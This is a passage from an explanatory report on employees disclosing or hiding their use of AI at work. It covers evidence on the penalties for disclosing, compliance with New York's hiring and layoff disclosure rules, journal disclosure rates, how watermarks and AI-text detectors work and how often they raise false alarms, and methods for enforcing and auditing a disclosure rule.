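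The Microsoft engineers also rated identical code as worse, and its author as less competent, when the author was labeled as junior. Disclosing AI use didn't add to this penalty at Microsoft, but it might in an office less used to AI.

The same penalty for disclosing AI use can affect people differently. Suppose a promotion requires a score of 70, and two colleagues would score 80 and 72. If each loses five points for disclosing, only the second misses the promotion. The lower-scoring colleague is more likely to belong to a group that reviewers already mark down.

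Disclosure may more often hurt people who write in a second language. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026) found that fear of being judged negatively discouraged students of English for academic purposes from disclosing AI use. Several worried that teachers would doubt their competence even if AI had helped only a little, and uncertainty about the rules added to the fear. Under a strict rule, an employee who has AI correct the grammar of every email would have to disclose it every time, while a fluent colleague would almost never have to. The same applies to a dyslexic employee, whose disclosures might also reveal a disability. The organizers of the FAccT workshop argue for protecting people from unnecessary exposure, and that is a good reason to exempt grammar and spelling help from disclosure.

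Keeping quiet doesn't fully protect people either. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2025) uses the term "perceptual harms" for what people suffer when others merely suspect them of using AI. Even a writer who used no AI, and so has nothing to disclose, can be harmed this way.

### How many people hide it

Survey results differ on how common concealment is. FIU's *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 workplace survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools, often because they feared others would think they were cutting corners or question their competence. In Atlassian's 2026 survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers.

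People may have become more open between the two surveys, but the questions also differ. A worker can be open about using ChatGPT in general, such as by mentioning it at lunch, and still not disclose it in a report that a promotion depends on. The freelancers who disclosed only when asked might also have counted themselves as open.

Someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it in a survey. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of others' use. Some of that gap could come from people overestimating others' use rather than hiding their own, but it suggests treating any survey figure for openness as a maximum.

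Hiding AI use also keeps useful knowledge private. If an analyst has found a reliable way to have AI check invoices but tells nobody, her employer can't teach it to others. Nor can her employer find out that a colleague's undisclosed method misreads every invoice in euros.

People can also feel pressure to hide AI's failures. A lecturer surveyed by Wei and colleagues preferred to keep quiet at work about an AI experiment that had gone wrong, because the other staff "are in love with AI". Another respondent was pleased with their work but wary of disclosing AI's part in it: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Both were hiding something to fit the opinions around them, so an employer that merely replaces disapproval of AI with enthusiasm may change what people hide.

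### How expecting disclosure changes the work

People may work differently when they know others will see their AI use. To test this, Almog (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2025) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to categorize images with AI recommendations. An HR evaluator's feedback would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers learned that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

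| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to choose whoever would be most accurate in the same AI-assisted task. They still took less of the AI's advice and made more mistakes. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong record didn't help.

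Almog also let workers choose whether their public feedback would highlight their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show their reliance on AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. They apparently worried about seeming unable to make up their own minds.

Creative workers reacted in the opposite way. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow et al. had design students make two images about beauty with an AI image generator. They asked the students to assume that viewers would learn about the AI's use in one image but not in the other. The table counts the students whose work showed each pattern.

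| What the students did | Expecting no disclosure | Expecting disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to keep the image realistic | 12 | 1 |
| Went beyond realism | 3 | 16 |
| Worked toward a strong idea of their own | 9 | 3 |
| Followed the AI's ideas | 5 | 11 |

Everyone made the undisclosed image first, so practice or boredom could explain part of the change. A second experiment randomly assigned designers to the conditions and had them make "A Portrait of a Good Life". Those who expected disclosure wrote shorter prompts and reported less effort. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* concludes that most creators withdraw from the creative process when they expect disclosure, because they fear that the audience won't recognize their contribution.

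Ordinary viewers in the first experiment found the images made for disclosure more original but less appealing, and about equal in quality. A label stating that the designer had worked with AI lowered all their ratings, mainly because they assumed less effort had gone into the image. Expert judges in the second experiment did not react to the label this way.

Disclosure made Upwork workers use AI less, but it made designers delegate more to it. The effects probably differed because the audiences would learn different things. The Upwork evaluator would see how much AI the workers had used, and workers could lower that amount by ignoring good advice. The designers' audience would see only that AI was involved, however hard the designers had worked, so they could get no credit for extra effort. A disclosure rule can avoid both problems by requiring people to say what they decided and checked.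 Employees can then improve their disclosures by checking more, and they gain nothing by refusing the AI's help.

### When the penalty is deserved

Trusting someone less because they used AI can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, since AI use can be real information about a person. Suppose that half the applicants for a job write well. Without AI, 80% of the good writers and 20% of the poor ones send a polished letter, so an applicant who sends one has an 80% chance of being a good writer. With AI, 90% of both groups send one, so the chance is 50%. An employer who learns that an applicant with a polished letter used AI is right to lower its estimate from 80% to 50%.

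If half the applicants use AI without mentioning it, and the employer knows this, a polished letter means there is about a 61% chance that the applicant writes well. Disclosing AI use lowers that to 50%, a loss of 11 points instead of 30. The penalty shrinks because the employer can no longer infer from silence that an applicant wrote the letter alone. Once everyone uses AI, disclosing it carries no penalty, and the employer needs another way to find good writers, such as a short supervised test.

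This account can't explain all the evidence. Trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people already knew about the AI, so the disclosure told them nothing new. Acar and colleagues found that women and older workers were penalized more for the same code, which is hard to justify as a judgment of skill.

The clearest sign of prejudice comes from the workers Almog rehired. They rated one another as possible partners, and their pay depended on the partner's accuracy in a second job that also came with AI recommendations, so a partner's ability to work without AI should hardly have mattered. But they marked a partner down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

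The penalty is easier to defend when the writer's effort is part of what the reader wants. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticized the use of AI for social tasks much more than for technical ones such as writing code or organizing schedules. People saw it as a sign that the person cared less. An employee who learns that a chatbot wrote her manager's condolences can reasonably conclude that he spent little time on them.

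Dana's manager would also deserve to lose some trust if he had let the chatbot judge her, because the committee wanted his opinion. He wouldn't deserve to lose any if he had used it to turn his own judgments into paragraphs. The label "Written with AI assistance" alone would expose him to the same loss of trust in both cases.

### Reducing the cost

A more specific statement would separate those two cases. *AI Disclosure*, a 2026 paper by IBM researchers, examines how finer-grained statements and supportive social conditions could reduce the stigma people perceive. But perceived stigma can change without a change in the penalty people actually receive. Wei and colleagues' respondents were more comfortable disclosing if they could explain how little AI had done, while Schilke and Reimann found that even disclosing "only proofreading" reduced trust.

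Atlassian found that the stated reason for using AI also matters. Workers who wrote that AI had helped them support the team and the client did better than those who wrote that it had saved them time. Among evaluators, 56% gave the first group credit for effort, compared with 45% for the second, and 51% would recommend the first group, compared with 43% for the second. Both groups still did worse than people who didn't mention AI. Teaching employees to call every use of AI a service to the team would be a poor policy, because readers would soon discount the phrase.

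The evidence for supportive norms is stronger, though still indirect. Hwang and colleagues found freelancers most willing to disclose when clients explicitly encouraged AI use. In Atlassian's experiment, the difference in perceived laziness almost disappeared among people whose companies celebrated AI. But participants described their own workplaces, and people who like AI may be more likely to work at such companies. An employer that tells skeptical staff to celebrate AI may not get the same result.

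Managers can help by disclosing first. The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, which summarizes the work of Reif and colleagues, advises managers to use generative AI openly to show that it is safe to do so. The advice fits the legitimacy theory, since a practice looks more normal when the boss does it, but it is an inference from experiments that didn't test managers disclosing first. Staff may learn only to praise the tool unless the manager also mentions failures, for example by telling the team that AI drafted the agenda and got the audit date wrong.

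Employers can also ask everyone for the same disclosure, so that answering doesn't single anyone out. Schilke and Reimann found that mandatory disclosure still reduced trust, but they tested strangers in an experiment, not an office where every report has the same field. The Microsoft study was closer to that setting, because every commit message stated whether its author had used AI. It found no penalty, though the engineers' familiarity with AI could equally explain that. Schilke and Reimann warn that without strong enforcement of a mandate, the people who comply are penalized while others avoid the penalty.

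Finally, an employer can keep records of AI use away from whoever decides pay and promotion. Almog's experiment gives this remedy the most direct support, since workers did better when the evaluator saw only their results. But the remedy won't remove the whole problem, because in a companion study people relied less on AI when others could see it, even though no money depended on the impression they made.

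A company can't completely separate disclosure from appraisal when the same person reads the disclosure and appraises whoever made it. Dana's committee needs to know what her manager checked, and one of its members may later decide his bonus. The company could give the committee his statement but keep his prompts and editing history out of his appraisal. It could also tell whoever appraises him to judge whether his reports are accurate and fair, and to ignore how much of the wording came from AI. If he passed on a summary of customer comments without reading any of the comments, that should still count against him, as it would if a human assistant had written the summary.

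## Checking whether disclosures are made and accurate

Dana's promotion committee can read her manager's statement about AI, but it can't tell from it whether he left anything out. An employer, regulator or journal that requires disclosure has the same problem with many people at once. It needs to know who should have disclosed but didn't, and which disclosures are false.

### New York City's hiring law

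Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires New York City employers that use certain hiring software to notify applicants and publish a yearly audit of the software for race and gender bias. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for these notices and audits in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined applicant might.

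Trained searchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Some documents were hard to find even for these searchers, because employers had put them in page footers, drop-down menus or long lists of other legal notices.

Some of these 95% of employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it heavily, and the employer judges whether it does. An employer with no notice on its website may have used no such software, decided that the law didn't cover what it used, ignored the law, or emailed the notice to people after they applied. The students didn't apply, so they would not have seen an emailed notice. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

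Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in the city.

Some employers also appear to have hidden unfavorable audits. The audits report impact ratios, which compare the rate at which the software selects people from one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Fines under Local Law 144 run up to $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so an employer with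 a bad result may find it cheaper not to publish it.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

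The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the agency. An applicant therefore had to find out that software had ranked her, suspect a violation, and then get her complaint through the hotline. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Layoff notices that never mention AI

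Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, which technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers in almost a year, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and found none that cited AI. The number citing AI was still zero in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

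None of the 162 employers checked the box. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 2% of them and all had answered honestly, the chance of this would have been only about 4%. If the true share was 1%, the chance would have been about 20%. The result is therefore good evidence that AI layoffs weren't both widespread and honestly reported, but it can't show whether AI caused few large layoffs in New York or employers didn't report the ones it caused.

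Some evidence supports the innocent explanation. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that in an August survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, AI use had risen notably but very few firms had laid people off because of it. Some had cut back on hiring instead, which a layoff form would not record.

The form also makes it easy to leave the box blank. National Law Review points out that the state added the question without amending the layoff law, so employers may think that answering is optional or that AI must be the only cause. A company that wants to avoid headlines has little reason to check the box when in doubt. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle when the governor announced the plan.

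New York's legislature has passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would require more disclosure. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Companies with no layoffs to announce would at least have to report a number, although they would still decide for themselves what counts as "because of AI".

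### Research papers

Academic publishing offers a better test, because researchers can compare what authors disclose with signs of AI in the text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly always one that requires disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing.

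The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. The true gap is probably smaller, because they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, though some journals ask for them elsewhere. Their method also can't distinguish a paragraph AI generated from one where it only corrected the grammar, a use many policies exempt from disclosure.

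*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that requires disclosure of AI use. By March 2025 the detector flagged 11.2% of articles, but only a small number of the journal's articles acknowledged using AI.

Disclosure is much more common at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, whereas EMNLP let them use the main text or a checklist. Computer scientists may use AI more and mind admitting it less, but having a visible place to disclose it probably helped.

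Having more disclosures did not make them informative. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, one of the uses that researchers surveyed in the same study thought least needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use those researchers most wanted to know about. Of those surveyed, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so.

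### What a missing disclosure can prove

A missing disclosure proves that someone broke a rule only if the investigator knows that the person used AI, that the rule covered that use, and that any disclosure would have been where the investigator looked. The students in New York knew at most the third. An employer investigating its own staff can often establish all three from its software licenses, login records and written rule.

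If every report has a required field for AI use, leaving it blank breaks the rule whether or not the author used AI, and "No AI used" is a claim that an employer can check.

### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

Three kinds of software can check a finished file for signs of AI use, and a positive result means something different for each.

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file, based on an open standard developed by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others. They work in four steps:

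1. The camera, image generator or editing program writes a record of what it did.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes if the content does.
3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature and calculates the fingerprint again.

If both match, the record is the one the tool signed and the content hasn't changed since. But the tool can record only what happens inside it. A program can accurately record that a person typed a caption, even if the person was copying it from a chatbot on another screen.

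A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. Someone with the key can later count the favored words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favored words, and the odds of using 130 or more by chance are less than 1 in 50,000. Short texts are harder to judge. In a 50-word email, 33 favored words is nearly the same proportion, but the odds of a person using that many or more by chance are about 1 in 60. Google's SynthID-Text uses a more elaborate form of the same idea.

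Developers can build an AI-text detector that doesn't rely on a watermark by training a model on many human and AI texts. The model scores how closely a new text resembles the AI texts rather than the human ones, and the detector flags any text that scores above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more AI text but also flags more text that people wrote themselves.

Error rates vary widely between detectors. Before generative AI became popular, the one used on *JAMA Network Open* flagged between 0% and 2.2% of each month's articles, and nearly all of these must have been false alarms. It flagged only 40% of the papers that disclosed using AI, though some authors may have used too little AI to reach its 10% cutoff. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages written either by humans or by AI. Pangram did best, with almost no errors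 of either kind, and was the only one to keep false alarms within 0.5% without missing much AI text. Text that mixes human and AI writing, which is what most offices produce, is harder to classify.

| Check | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Which tool or company signed the record, and that the content hasn't changed since | Almost nothing, because many tools write no record and a file can lose one |
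| Watermark | A particular supplier's model probably chose much of the wording | Only that this supplier's mark is not detectable |
| AI-text detector | The wording resembles AI text | The wording doesn't resemble AI text closely enough to reach the cutoff |

Marks can also disappear in ordinary editing, so their absence never proves that a person did the work.

None of these checks shows who came up with the ideas. A chatbot's verdict on Dana, rewritten in her manager's own words, would probably pass all three. The warehouse memo would probably fail, even though most of its reasons came from the operations manager.

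### How many accusations would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest authors when few are dishonest. Suppose a company has 1,000 reports whose authors all stated that they used no AI, but 50 of the reports contain AI text. A detector that catches 70% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 35 reports correctly and 19 wrongly, so about a third of the flagged reports would contain no AI text.

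| | 50 of 1,000 contain AI text | 500 of 1,000 contain AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 35 | 350 |
| False flags | 19 | 10 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 35% | under 3% |
| AI-written reports missed | 15 | 150 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the share of wrong accusations differs because the first company has 950 honest reports that could be wrongly flagged and the second has only 500. An advertised false-alarm rate of 2% therefore doesn't mean that 2% of accusations are wrong. To work out the share that are wrong, a company also has to know how common hidden AI use is.

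Repeated testing makes this worse. If false flags are independent, someone who writes one report a month without AI has about an even chance of at least one within three years. They probably aren't independent, though. He and Bu warn that detection can confuse AI text with formulaic technical prose or with the English of non-native speakers, so the same few employees could keep having to defend themselves.

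A detector is more useful for estimating how common undisclosed use is across a whole group:

share with AI text = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first company, the detector flags 54 reports, or 5.4%. The formula gives (5.4 − 2) / (70 − 2), which is 5%, the correct share, without identifying any author. For *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 40% would put the share of articles with AI text at about 24%. A catch rate of 100% would put it at about 9%. Even the lower figure is far above the share of authors who disclosed.

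A detector's flag on an individual's work can justify asking to see drafts or discussing it with them, but not punishment. A disclosure made beforehand can protect the writer. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* notes that it can serve as evidence of how much AI an author used when a detector wrongly suggests more.

### Four ways to enforce a rule

An employer that can't rely on detectors can check records, require sworn statements, punish false statements, or forgive people who come forward. Little research compares these methods for AI disclosure, so the comparison below is based mostly on reasoning from the cases above.

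| Method | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of contribution records | Tests whether a statement matches the work | Takes time, and misses AI use that the person kept out of the record |
| Sworn statements | Cover every document cheaply and leave no excuse of misunderstanding | Dishonest people sign too |
| Penalties for false disclosure | Deter deliberate lies, if people expect someone to check | Can make silence safer than an answer |
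| Amnesty for late disclosure | Brings out uses that no check would have found | People may wait to see whether anyone suspects them |

Spot checks make the other three methods effective. If a company checks one report in ten at random, someone who hides AI use in four reports a year has a 34% chance of having at least one of them checked in the first year, and a 72% chance within three years. But the check must be able to detect hidden AI use. A reviewer who only confirms that the log exists will miss an AI's ranking that the manager copied in by hand, but asking the manager to explain the ranking may reveal it.

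A sworn statement is one made under a legal penalty for lying. The declarations that Australia's Fair Work Commission requires are close to sworn statements, since knowingly giving the Commission false information is a crime. Few employers need this for a memo, where a signed certificate that a specific check was done would be enough.

Penalties can backfire if they apply only to what people disclose. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes an unfavorable audit gives opponents evidence against it, while one that publishes nothing has rarely faced consequences. Employers should therefore penalize blank disclosures as well as false ones, and treat hiding a permitted use of AI as worse than the use itself.

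An amnesty should end when the company tells someone that it has selected their work for a check. Otherwise people would have good reason to say nothing until then. The amnesty should excuse the failure to disclose, but people should still have to repair any damage. If Dana's manager admits late that a chatbot summarized customer comments he never read, he could escape discipline, but he would still have to read the comments before the committee votes.

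### A short audit

An employer could audit its own disclosure rule once or twice a year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules for Local Law 144 leave auditors to decide how they get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Writing these decisions down before an audit starts makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result.

1. **List the work that the rule covers.** Use document systems, software purchases and hiring records. A list built from the disclosures themselves would leave out everyone who kept quiet.
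2. **Count the answers.** Separate "AI used", "no AI used" and blank, and follow up every blank.
3. **Draw a random sample that includes the "no AI" answers.** If a random 60 of those turn out to be true, the share of false ones is probably below 5%.
4. **Test one claim in each sampled statement.** If the author wrote that they checked the figures, open the source of two figures together. Ask them to explain one judgment in their own words.
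5. **Try the system from the outside.** Submit a test application and see whether the notice arrives. Send a test complaint and see who answers it.
6. **Have someone else repeat part of the review** without seeing the first reviewer's results. The 32 audits in New York show how much two reviews can differ.
7. **Correct the disclosures and report the totals to staff,** with honest misunderstandings separate from false statements. Many misunderstandings of the same kind mean that the rule needs rewriting.

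The auditors should see only the records they need for the sample.

### Signs of a rule that people follow only on paper

The researchers found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authorship, which they had suspected, did not explain the repetition. The statement included every detail that readers want, including a promise to take full responsibility, but a detector classified it as AI-generated.

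Patterns like this are warnings, and each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 95 ICLR submissions | Many authors used AI in the same way, or copied a recommended template |
| No disclosures at all | More than 750 New York layoff notices | AI caused few large layoffs |
| Disclosures only of harmless uses | ICLR statements, mostly about editing | Authors mostly used AI for editing |
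| Almost no bad results | 9 of 386 published impact ratios below 0.8 | The software in the published audits treated groups similarly |
| Reviews that find almost nothing | One problem in 32 audits reviewed by New York City | The companies complied, which the state's review made hard to believe |

Identical wording is weaker evidence of inaccurate disclosure when an employer supplies a template, because honest people using it will write similar statements. The template can require one detail specific to each person's work, such as which figure they corrected or which source they opened. If 40 managers all report correcting the same figure, the company can check their disclosures first.
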